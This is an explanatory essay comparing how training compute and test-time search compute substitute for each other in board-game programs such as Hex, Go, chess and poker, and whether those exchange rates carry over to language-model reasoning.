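# Training compute versus thinking compute: do board-game exchange rates hold for language model reasoning?

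## What does it mean to trade training compute for thinking compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer runs once to produce a model. Test-time compute, which many papers call inference compute, is the number of operations the finished model uses each time it makes a move or answers a question. More of either usually improves performance, so a weaker model that computes for longer can sometimes match a stronger model that responds quickly. In those cases, one kind of compute substitutes for the other, and we can ask at what rate.

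The cleanest example comes from the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained neural networks to play Hex and saved copies at many stages of training, then let each copy play with 1 to 512 positions of lookahead per move. A less trained copy with a lot of lookahead could play as well as a better trained copy with little. Ten times more training could replace roughly fifteen times more lookahead.

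*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar question for language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It compares a small model that could make many attempts or revise its work with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, using high-school competition mathematics problems. The small model often did better on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the extra attempts helped very little on the hardest ones.

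### What each budget costs

For language models there are two rules of thumb, and nearly every number in this field rests on them. Write N for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D for the number of tokens in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about 2N operations to run one token through the network, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per training token:

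- training compute ≈ 6ND
- test-time compute ≈ 2N × (tokens generated)

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, and generating a 1,000-token answer with it takes about 2 × 10¹³. The training run therefore uses as much compute as about three billion such answers.

The 2N figure leaves out the work of relating each new token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it hardly matters for the 1,024-token passages they mostly trained on, but it matters a good deal when a model writes tens of thousands of tokens before answering. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so for those models N must count only the parameters used.

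A game program's thinking compute per move is the number of positions it examines multiplied by the number of operations its network needs to evaluate one position.

### How a game program uses the two budgets

Players have no score of their own in Hex or chess, only results against other players. The Elo rating turns those results into a scale. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the expected score of the stronger player (wins, plus half of any draws) is

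E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%, or ten-to-one odds. In human chess, a beginner starts at around 800 and a professional is around 2400, according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs (Plaat, 2026). Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 to everybody's rating changes no prediction. Jones could therefore set perfect play at zero and give every weaker player a negative rating.

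During a game, such a program spends compute on tree search. It tries out moves and replies and builds a tree of the positions (nodes) that would follow. Monte Carlo tree search, the version relevant here, repeats four steps. The program first walks down the tree from the current position, preferring moves that have turned out well but sometimes trying those it has seldom explored. It then adds a new position at the end of that path. From there, it plays the game out with quick, more or less random moves. Finally, it uses the result to update the statistics of every move along the path. Repeating these steps more times improves the statistics and usually leads to a better move.

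All of this requires a simulator that computes the exact position that follows each move. In a board game, the rules serve as the simulator, and applying them takes almost no compute and produces no errors.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that puts a neural network inside this search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The probabilities steer the search towards promising moves, and the estimate replaces the random playout. The program learns by playing against itself, choosing every move by search, with the rules of the game determining the winner. Training then moves the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to those the search produced.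 The improved network makes the next round of searches better, and repeating this cycle takes the program from random play to superhuman play.

Search therefore sits in both budgets. Jones's networks trained on games with a 64-node search at every move, and the later experiment only changed the size of the search at playing time. A well-trained network also gets more out of each position: AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and lost none of their 100 games. (The two ran on quite different hardware, so this is an illustration and no measurement of a rate.)

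### How a language model uses more compute per question

A language model can spend extra compute on a question in parallel or in sequence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) and most recent work on the subject use this division.

Spending thinking compute in parallel means sampling many answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. If the model solves a certain problem 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which reaches 92% at k = 50. Coverage, or pass@k, is this chance averaged over a set of problems, which gives the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It is a generous measure because it counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which answer was right.

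Sequential compute goes into a single, longer attempt, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, checks them, backs up and revises. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such a chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end well. The pieces of text in the chain are called thinking tokens. Hybrid methods also exist, such as tree search over partial solutions.

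Sampling requires a way to choose among candidate answers, and whatever judges them is called a verifier. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Some verifiers are exact. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. A unit test runs a program and compares its output with the correct one, though it is exact only for the cases it tests. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* that many real applications have no high-quality verifier of this sort.

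The alternative is a learned verifier, often called a reward model, which is another network that estimates whether an answer is right. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, and a process reward model scores each step. Learned verifiers make mistakes, and sampling more answers makes it more likely that one will be wrong but score well. Snell and colleagues found that even plain best-of-n could exploit a process reward model trained on a public dataset. Running a learned verifier also takes operations, which should be counted in the test-time budget.

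AlphaZero's estimate of a half-played game is learned and fallible, like the learned verifiers used for language. Unlike language, though, a game always has an exact simulator and rules that settle the result of every finished game, so errors in the network's estimates keep getting corrected.

### Reading an exchange rate off a curve

An equal-performance curve connects every combination of training compute and test-time compute that gives the same performance, say 60% on some test. It works like a contour line on a map, with other curves for 70% and 80%. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances mean equal factors, and a factor of ten is one order of magnitude.

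The exchange rate is how many orders of magnitude of test-time compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. On the logarithmic plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, it is the steepness of the curve.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two models each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The small one has 1 billion parameters and the large one 10 billion, so by the 6ND rule they cost 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²² operations to train. Each takes the same test with a short and a long thinking budget:

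| | 2,000 tokens per answer | 40,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 60% |
| Large model | 60% | 75% |

The small model with long thinking matches the large model with short thinking, so both points lie on the 60% curve. By the 2N rule, the small model uses 2 × 10⁹ × 40,000 = 8 × 10¹³ operations per answer, and the large one uses 2 × 10¹⁰ × 2,000 = 4 × 10¹³. Moving from the small model to the large one multiplies training compute by ten and halves test-time compute. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 2 is about 0.3, so the slope is about −0.3 and the exchange rate is about 0.3.

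The lower the rate, the less extra thinking compute it takes to replace training compute. Jones's factor of fifteen corresponds to a rate of about 1.2. Some sources give the trade in the other direction. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* equates a tenfold increase in inference compute with 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, which is a rate between 1 and 2 in the convention used here.

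This way of measuring doesn't depend on the unit of performance. The curve requires only that we can tell when two results are equally good, which we can do with either Elo points or percentages of correct answers. These have no common scale, so there would otherwise be no sensible way to compare Hex with a mathematics test.

Training and thinking compute can replace each other only within limits. In Hex, the search cannot shrink below a single node, at which point more training has no lookahead left to replace. At the other end, a model may gain nothing from further thinking. The curve then looks something like an L, with a sloping stretch between two arms along which one kind of compute no longer replaces the other. The span is the range of compute over which the exchange works, and it needs to be stated separately for each budget. A single rate describes the whole sloping stretch only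 if it is straight, because the rate varies along a curved one.

### Tokens are not operations

In the example, the small model wrote 20 times as many tokens as the large one. Counting tokens would therefore give a rate of 1.3 (the logarithm of 20), whereas counting operations gave 0.3, because each token from the large model takes ten times as many operations.

The size of the gap depends on where the extra training compute went. If all of it went into a larger network, as in the example, the rate in tokens exceeds the rate in operations by 1. If it was split evenly between network size and data (on the logarithmic scale), the gap is 0.5. If the developer only trained the same network on more text, there is no gap.

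*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. One group needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that a group with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or a rate of 1.16 measured in tokens (the post itself gives 1.4). Converting this rate to operations would require the models' sizes, and each group mixes several. The sizes are known for one pair in the same analysis, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger model took nine times the training compute but has 1.4 times the active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so for that pair converting to operations lowers the rate by only 0.16.

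Attention, the part of the network that looks back over earlier text, has the opposite effect, because it adds more compute for whichever model writes more. Suppose the small model in the example is 2,048 units wide and the large one 5,120, which are plausible widths for their sizes. With the full formula from Kaplan and colleagues, the small model's 40,000 tokens take about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations instead of 8 × 10¹³, while the large model's total barely changes. The exchange rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Designs whose attention uses less compute would fall in between, but a rate for long reasoning based on 2N alone probably underestimates the compute that thinking takes.

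### One answer or a billion

An exchange rate per answer also does not determine which model to build. Training the large model in the example takes 5.4 × 10²² more operations, but by the simple 2N count it uses 4 × 10¹³ fewer per answer, so the two models use the same total compute at 1.35 billion answers. A developer who expects a million questions should train the small model and let it think, while one who expects a trillion should train the large one, even though the curve and the rate are identical. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that if the curve is straight and a developer can choose any point on it, the slope determines the best split of total compute between training and inference, but the best model size still depends on the number of answers.

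### What "carrying over" would require

The board-game result could fail to transfer to language models in separate ways, so it helps to split the claim into three.

Training compute can be traded for thinking compute only if a weaker language model, given more time, can match a stronger one on the same questions. Results on the hardest problems in the experiment by Snell and colleagues suggest that this may be true for only some questions.

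The rate has to be similar to the one in board games, about 1.2 when both sides are measured in operations. At a rate of 4, thinking could still substitute for training, but replacing a tenfold larger training run would take ten thousand times more thinking compute, and few people would call that the same trade.

The exchange rate also has to hold over a comparable range of training compute. A rate of 1.2 would matter little if it held only over a factor of three. If it held over a factor of a thousand, enough thinking compute could substitute for more than the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was roughly a factor of a hundred.

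## What exchange rate was measured in board games?

The rate of about 1.2 comes from one experiment by Jones on the board game Hex. The rules of Hex are the same on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder by changing only the board size. Jones trained AlphaZero agents from scratch on every board from 3×3 to 9×9, using networks of different sizes, and saved 2,800 snapshots from about 200 training runs.

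Games between these agents show which ones are better, but not how far the best one is from perfect play. Jones measured this by adding MoHex, an older Hex program that plays perfectly on boards this small, and fixing its rating at zero. An agent rated −500 would score about 5% against MoHex.

### 500 Elo for ten times the training

On each board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training compute follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when plotted against the logarithm of that compute. With very little training, the agents play about as well as random movers, and slightly more training makes no difference. Ratings then rise almost linearly and level off when the agents reach perfect play.

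Along the straight part, training with ten times as much compute adds about 500 Elo. Under the Elo formula, the better trained agent would be expected to score about 95% against the other, or odds of 18 to 1. Doubling the compute adds 150 Elo, for an expected score of 70%.

Larger boards need more compute to reach the same level, but the slope hardly changes. This was really the main result of the paper: Jones could predict how agents would do on a large board from cheap experiments on small ones. Other games behave in a similar way. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling with compute for agents trained on Connect Four and Pentago, and restates the law in a form that will be useful below. Give each player a strength γ, such that player A beats player B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). The Elo rating is then 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant, so a rating that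 rises in a straight line with log-compute means that γ is a power of compute. For Jones's 500 Elo, the power is 500/400:

γ ∝ (training compute)^1.25

### Ten times the training for fifteen times the search

Jones studied the trade-off by running the 9×9 snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes instead of their usual 64. The resulting equal-performance curves are close to straight lines on logarithmic axes. Their slope of 1.18 gives the factor of fifteen for each tenfold increase in training.

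Since the lines are straight, the factors multiply. A hundred times the training replaces 15 × 15 = 225 times the search. For a network of fixed size, operations and nodes go up and down together, so we can apply the rule to the number of nodes. Suppose that some snapshot needs the full 512 nodes to reach a certain rating. The rule then implies roughly this:

| Training compute | Nodes per move for the same rating |
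|---|---|
| 1× | 512 |
| 10× | 34 |
| 100× | 2.3 |
| 200× | 1 |

(If the extra training goes into a larger network, each node costs more operations, and the number of nodes has to fall faster than this.)

The smallest search in the table is one node, the minimum possible, where the agent plays the move its network initially prefers. The largest is 512 nodes because Jones stopped there, and a larger search might have replaced even more training.

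The measured range of search, a factor of 512, corresponds to a factor of about 200 in training. Most of that difference lies below the usual setting of 64 nodes. Cutting search from 64 nodes to one requires about 34 times more training to compensate, while raising it from 64 to 512 reduces the training needed by only a factor of six. Adding search to the usual setting would therefore replace much less of an expensive training run than the figure of 200 suggests.

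The compute involved was also tiny. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a general formula for how performance changes with scale. It reanalyses Jones's data for one of the networks and gives a figure of about 4.12 million operations per node. A 512-node search with that network therefore takes about 2 billion operations. A language model with 10 billion parameters uses ten times that to produce one token.

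The same reanalysis shows that search affects ratings in a regular way. Its formula, fitted to the ratings at smaller searches, accurately predicted the ratings at larger ones. But every network had trained with 64-node searches, so the experiments did not measure how the exchange rate changes when agents train with smaller or larger searches, such as 8 or 800 nodes.

A bigger limitation is that Jones measured the rate in one game, on a board with 81 cells, using one search method, over less than three orders of magnitude of search. Other games give some support for the gain of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, but only for training. A game could easily have the same training slope and respond quite differently to search. Jones warns that the pattern may be unique to Hex.

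Measuring the exchange rate again would not require a large laboratory. *hexbot part 4* (2026), an entry in a hobbyist's series on building a Hex program, describes a way to measure the single-node end of the curve. The program's network plays its first choice without search, and the method looks for the tree-search setting that wins about half its games against the network. The project has 142 saved copies of the network to rate, and each game can take minutes, so the method uses Bayesian inference to estimate the matching search strength from a few games. Comparing the results with each copy's training compute would show how much search a given amount of training is worth.

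### Why a small search can replace a lot of training

Jones was surprised at first that training compute and thinking compute substitute for each other so readily. It seems odd that a search of a few hundred nodes, which takes a moment, can make up for a shortage of training, which takes hours or days.

Jones's explanation is that search solves a much smaller problem than training. Search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions it might meet. A 9×9 Hex board has 81 cells, each empty or occupied by one of two players, which gives about 4 × 10³⁸ arrangements. Most of them could never occur in a real game, but the rest are still far too many to learn one at a time. A search can ignore all of these except the few that might follow from the current position, but the agent has to search again at the next move.

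This explains why search takes little compute. Training can replace search because AlphaZero's network learns largely by imitating its own past searches. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built just before AlphaZero, learned the same way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero's search as a "policy improvement operator".

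In its first three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move (a simulation is one pass down the tree, and adds about one node). If a game lasts 200 moves, that makes nearly a billion searches and about 1.6 trillion simulations. A program that skips some of this training and searches harder during a match does the same sort of work later, and only for the positions that come up. I expect some exchange rate to exist in any system built like this, but nothing in this argument implies that it should be 1.2.

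### A game of random draws

Jones also describes a toy model, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that comes surprisingly close to the Hex results. Two players draw random numbers from the same distribution, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player's compute is the number of draws they get.

If one player makes n draws and the other makes m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The first player therefore wins with probability n / (n + m), so the odds are n to m, the ratio of their compute. In the notation above, γ is the number of draws. Ten times the compute gives odds of 10 to 1, which is by definition a lead of 400 Elo.

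Jones measured 500, so the odds in Hex grow somewhat faster than the ratio of compute:

| Compute advantage | Odds in the toy model | Odds at 500 Elo per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10× | 10 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 100× | 100 to 1 | 316 to 1 |

For small advantages, the toy game's curve and the Hex curves are hard to tell apart. Perhaps a Hex agent has, in effect, a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and the agent with the best strategy in its pool wins. Jones treats the match as a possible coincidence, which seems right, partly because the toy game has no perfect play. Someone can always draw a higher number, so its curve never levels off as the Hex curves do.

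The model also has only one kind of compute, so it can't predict an exchange rate without a further assumption. If training and search multiplied, so that ten times more of either gave ten times as many draws, the rate would be 1. That is close to 1.18, but the model doesn't imply that they multiply.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

Silver and colleagues made a much larger-scale comparison in Go. After the three-day run, they trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, for about 40 days and entered it in a tournament with DeepMind's earlier Go programs. They also entered its network without search, so that it played whichever move it gave the highest probability. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

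| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo to AlphaGo Zero's rating, which corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 against the same network without search. In the bottom two rows, the network without search is rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 graphics processors and searched for five seconds. The network would win about 37% of their games. AlphaGo Fan had a different design and learned partly from human games, so the small gap partly reflects better engineering, not just more training. Still, much of the playing strength that took 176 processors in 2015 was available from a network without search two years later.

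The smaller network ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so it could run about 20,000 in five seconds. The deeper network was presumably slower, perhaps by half. At either speed, the 2,130-point gain averages roughly 500 Elo per tenfold increase in search. The first simulations probably contributed more than the last, as they do in chess engines.

This isn't an exchange rate yet, because both players use the same network. We need a less trained network that, by searching, matches the rating a more trained one reaches without search. Silver and colleagues don't report such a match, but their figures allow a rough bound. The second AlphaGo Zero's network trained for 40 days and reached only 3,055 without search. The first AlphaGo Zero, searching for 0.4 seconds per move, was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and so well above 3,055, after 36 hours of training. The second network had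 trained about 27 times as long.

If the two runs used similar hardware, training time is a fair measure of training compute, and the later network had 27 times as much as the 36-hour program. The 36-hour program used 1,600 evaluations per move by a network half as deep, equivalent to about 800 by the later network, and the later network used only one. A factor of 800 in search against a factor of 27 in training gives a rate of log 800 / log 27, or about 2.0. The true rate is lower, because the 36-hour program was a good deal stronger than the later network alone. An even less trained version would have matched that network, so the true training factor is larger than 27.

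So the rate in Go was probably below 2. This is consistent with Jones's 1.2 but is only weak evidence for it, and it comes from two training runs that weren't designed to measure the rate. I would still give it some weight, because it covers nearly three orders of magnitude of search in a much harder game.

### Where the factor of 100,000 comes from

Noam Brown, who built champion poker programs before working on reasoning models at OpenAI, has often used AlphaGo Zero to argue that language models should think for longer. In *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) still shows the program with and without search just before asking whether there is a general way to scale inference compute in language models. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says that the original AlphaGo took about 30 seconds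 per move and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly.

People tend to repeat a larger and more precise number, which Brown posted on Twitter when he joined OpenAI in July 2023. He wrote that search improved AlphaGo Zero as much as scaling up its pretraining by about 100,000 times would, and put its rating at roughly 5,200 Elo with search and 3,000 without.

DeepMind measured those two ratings. The factor of 100,000 is an extrapolation from them, and it requires an assumption about how much Elo each increase in training would add. Spreading 2,130 points over five orders of magnitude gives 426 Elo per tenfold, which is between the toy model's 400 and Jones's 500. That's a reasonable assumption, but the answer is very sensitive to it:

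| Assumption | Extra training needed to match search |
|---|---|
| 400 Elo per tenfold of training (toy model) | about 210,000× |
| 426 Elo per tenfold (implied by Brown's figure) | 100,000× |
| 500 Elo per tenfold (Hex) | about 18,000× |
| Exchange rate of 1.18, with 20,000 simulations to replace | about 4,500× |

The last two rows both use Jones's results but differ by a factor of four. All of the estimates also assume that a straight line continues for three to five orders of magnitude beyond the network DeepMind trained. It's fair to conclude that a Go network would need thousands of times more training to reach a rating of 5,185 without search, and perhaps far more, but I wouldn't rely on the order of magnitude of any estimate.

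Shorter extrapolations are safer. A contributor to the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* suggests using Jones's paper to estimate how much more training AlphaGo Zero's network would need to match AlphaGo Fan. The gap is 89 Elo, so at 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training, closing it would take only about 50% more. The same contributor also mentions reaching AlphaGo Master's rating of 4,858 without search, which would take about 4,000 times more training.

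Brown also gives a figure of 100,000 for poker, which is easy to confuse with the Go figure. In No Priors' *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, an interview from Brown's time at Meta, Brown traces it to a 2015 match. A poker program that had trained for two months on about a thousand processors played every hand instantly and lost to human professionals, who stopped to think when a decision was hard. Brown then found that adding search during play would have helped as much as making the model and its training about 100,000 times larger. In the previous three years of doctoral work, Brown had scaled the program up by a factor of about 100.

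The poker "model" was a program that sorted billions of possible hands into groups and treated all the hands in a group alike, rather than a neural network. It grew by using more groups (5,000 at first, later 90,000). Brown's slides show the effect of planning in a medium-sized poker game, with a 2017 paper by Brown and Tuomas Sandholm as the source. The poker figure is therefore based on its own analysis, but it concerns a different kind of program, so we can infer little from it about how large a Go network would have to be.

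### Chess without search

In chess, researchers have trained networks specifically to play without searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate how likely each legal move was to lead to a win. It then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network had 270 million parameters and chose moves by scoring each legal option and playing the one with the highest score, without considering the opponent's replies.

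The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against humans on Lichess. It also solved difficult puzzles and did well in positions it had never seen, so it had not just memorised Stockfish's answers.

Engines that search remain stronger, though it's hard to say by how much. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at 3444 on a computer rating list from April 2026. These ratings can't be compared directly with 2895, because Elo differences are only meaningful within one pool of players. The engines' ratings come from slower games against each other, while the 2895 comes from blitz games against people on a website.

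The 2895 rating also isn't a limit on how well chess networks can play without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by developers of Leela's networks, points out that the Lichess network was built to distil a search algorithm into a transformer, not to play as strongly as possible.

The network doesn't search when it plays, but it learned from 15.3 billion estimates, each produced by a Stockfish search. Those searches should count as part of the training compute. Counting only the operations used to adjust the network would make training look like a much better substitute for search than it was.

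Another result from the same set-up complicates the idea of a fixed rate. AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move had done better than the 270-million-parameter network on a set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports closing that gap with a network of the same size, trained on the same kind of Stockfish data. The main change was in how the network learned to estimate winning chances. The earlier method divided the range of chances into bins and treated exactly one bin as correct, while the new one also gave some credit to neighbouring bins, so small errors were penalised less than large ones. Puzzles are a narrower test than whole games, but here a change in the training method made up for 400 simulations per move.

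## Does search still replace training when the rules are learned, hidden or played by a language model?

Five features of Hex, Go and chess help to make search pay:

- The rules determine exactly which position follows each move.
- They also settle the result of every finished game.
- A player has at most a few hundred legal moves to choose from.
- The network that evaluates positions has trained on positions of the same kind.
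- Training itself uses search, so the network learns to support one.

A language model answering an ordinary question may have none of these. Results from game programs that lack one or more of them suggest which ones matter.

### Learned rules

During a search, AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise when the game has ended. MuZero, the DeepMind program that followed it, learns a substitute for all three. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's network, which has three parts. The first converts the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. The third estimates from a hidden state which move is best and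 how the game will end.

MuZero's search runs entirely on hidden states, which need not resemble a board because training only requires accurate predictions of moves, points and results up to five steps ahead. The program gets a list of legal moves for the real position, but deeper in the tree its search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

In Go, having to learn the rules did not measurably weaken MuZero's play. It had trained with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search for up to 10 seconds, a hundred times longer, it matched a version of AlphaZero that had the same search time and the real rules.

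Extra search helped MuZero less in Atari video games than in Go. MuZero trained on the Atari games with 50 simulations per move. Across 57 games, its average score rose slightly with more search, levelled off at about 100 simulations and then dipped a little. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, which would make long searches unreliable.

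### Exact rules alone are not enough

If that explanation were complete, giving MuZero the real rules would make longer searches help again. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go.

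With the learned model, agents that searched at test time scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that didn't. Raising the search to 625 simulations, far more than in training, left the median score 4.7 points below the usual setting. With an exact simulator, larger searches no longer lowered scores, but they raised them by only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which a player can't see. So errors in the learned rules explain only part of the plateau.

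Most of these tasks left little for search to add after training. An agent that searched during training but not afterwards reached 90% of full MuZero's score, while one that looked only one step ahead during training reached 47%. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum upright, gained much from search at test time.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every move instead of concentrating on those the network recommends. Scores collapsed, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, a five-step breadth-first search tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This search did much worse than playing the network's first choice. The network had trained mostly on positions that follow from sensible moves, so its estimates after unlikely moves were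 poor, and the highest estimate was often much too high.

A last experiment comes closest to testing whether search can make up for missing training. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the exact simulator helped, especially after training on few mazes, but performance levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. It began to fall at 3,125 simulations with the exact simulator, and after 125 with the learned model.

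### Hidden cards

In chess, a player can work out the best move from the current position alone. This fails in games with hidden information, as *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows with a small game called Coin Toss. Player 1 sees how a coin lands and either sells it or plays on. On average, selling earns 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

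Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Swapping the two selling prices raises this to 75%, even though the guessing stage doesn't change. A search that covers only the guessing stage therefore can't find either answer.

Poker programs therefore start from a blueprint, a complete but rough strategy for a simplified version of the game. During play, they solve the current part again in more detail. The simplest method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe, because an opponent who has played differently can exploit it. Safe methods let the imagined opponent in the search choose to take whatever they could have won against the blueprint instead of playing on. This ensures that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the old one.

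Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, used a similar approach. Its blueprint strategy was detailed for the early betting rounds but only approximate for the later ones, and it computed a new strategy for those when it reached them (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*).

Hidden information also makes it harder to stop a search early. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and then use its network's estimate of the position it reaches. In poker, a position has no single value, because its value depends on how both players would play every hand they might hold. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos stop the search early and let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, so the program has to prepare for all of them.

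Pluribus, a 2019 program that beat professionals at six-player poker, used an extended version of this method. It ran on 28 processor cores and cost under $150 to train, while Libratus took about 3 million core-hours to train. Pluribus also had other improvements, so the difference in training doesn't measure how much training the search replaced.

These methods work only when the number of hidden possibilities is small. In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown counts 1,326 possible hands for an opponent in two-player hold'em. In the board game Stratego, the hidden pieces can be arranged in close to 40 factorial ways, or about 10⁴⁸, which is too many for the poker methods.

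### How much training did search replace in poker?

Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper, the source of the poker chart in Brown's slides, has enough data to roughly check Brown's claim that adding search helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger.

The paper compares blueprints that sort hands into different numbers of groups. It measures exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than perfect play would lose. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, and lower is better. These are the results for two cut-down versions of hold'em, with the best of the new search methods that the paper introduces:

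| Game | Groups | Blueprint alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| | 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.9 |
| | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| | 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 |
| | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the flop game, the smallest blueprint with search (9.6) nearly matches one 150 times larger without it (9.1). This comparison requires no extrapolation.

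In the turn game, adding search to the smallest blueprint cut exploitability by a factor of six, while using 100 times more groups, the full range measured, roughly halved it. If every further hundredfold increase halved exploitability again, matching the search would take about 180,000 times more groups. This is close to Brown's figure, which may come from a similar calculation.

The trend can't continue that far, though. The turn game has about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, only 276,000 times the smallest number of groups. A blueprint that treated each situation separately would have no grouping errors, so its exploitability should be close to zero. The true factor for this game is therefore probably below 180,000, though it could be in the tens of thousands.

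These factors aren't exchange rates, because they leave out how much compute the search used. They do show that search can replace a great deal of advance computation even when information is hidden, provided the search handles that information properly. The unsafe method doesn't, and in a larger version of the flop game it raised the exploitability of the 30,000-group blueprint from 41 to 397.

### Search with a partner

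Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. According to *Learned Belief Search* (2021), the programs that played best with copies of themselves at the time combined a trained policy, called a blueprint, with SPARTA, a search method by Lerer and colleagues.

*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) tests another way to think before a move, which is to continue training the network briefly on the current situation. This counts as test-time compute because the program uses it at every move, even though it goes into adjusting the network. Looking three moves ahead took 88 seconds per move. The approach also made it feasible to plan for both players jointly. SPARTA would have had to search about 20²⁰ combinations of strategies to plan one move for each player.

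The new method beat SPARTA only slightly in normal Hanabi, probably because the blueprint was already extremely strong. Hanabi has a maximum score, so a strong blueprint leaves search little room to improve, much as in Hex near perfect play. The new method's advantage was much clearer in a harder variant with only two hints.

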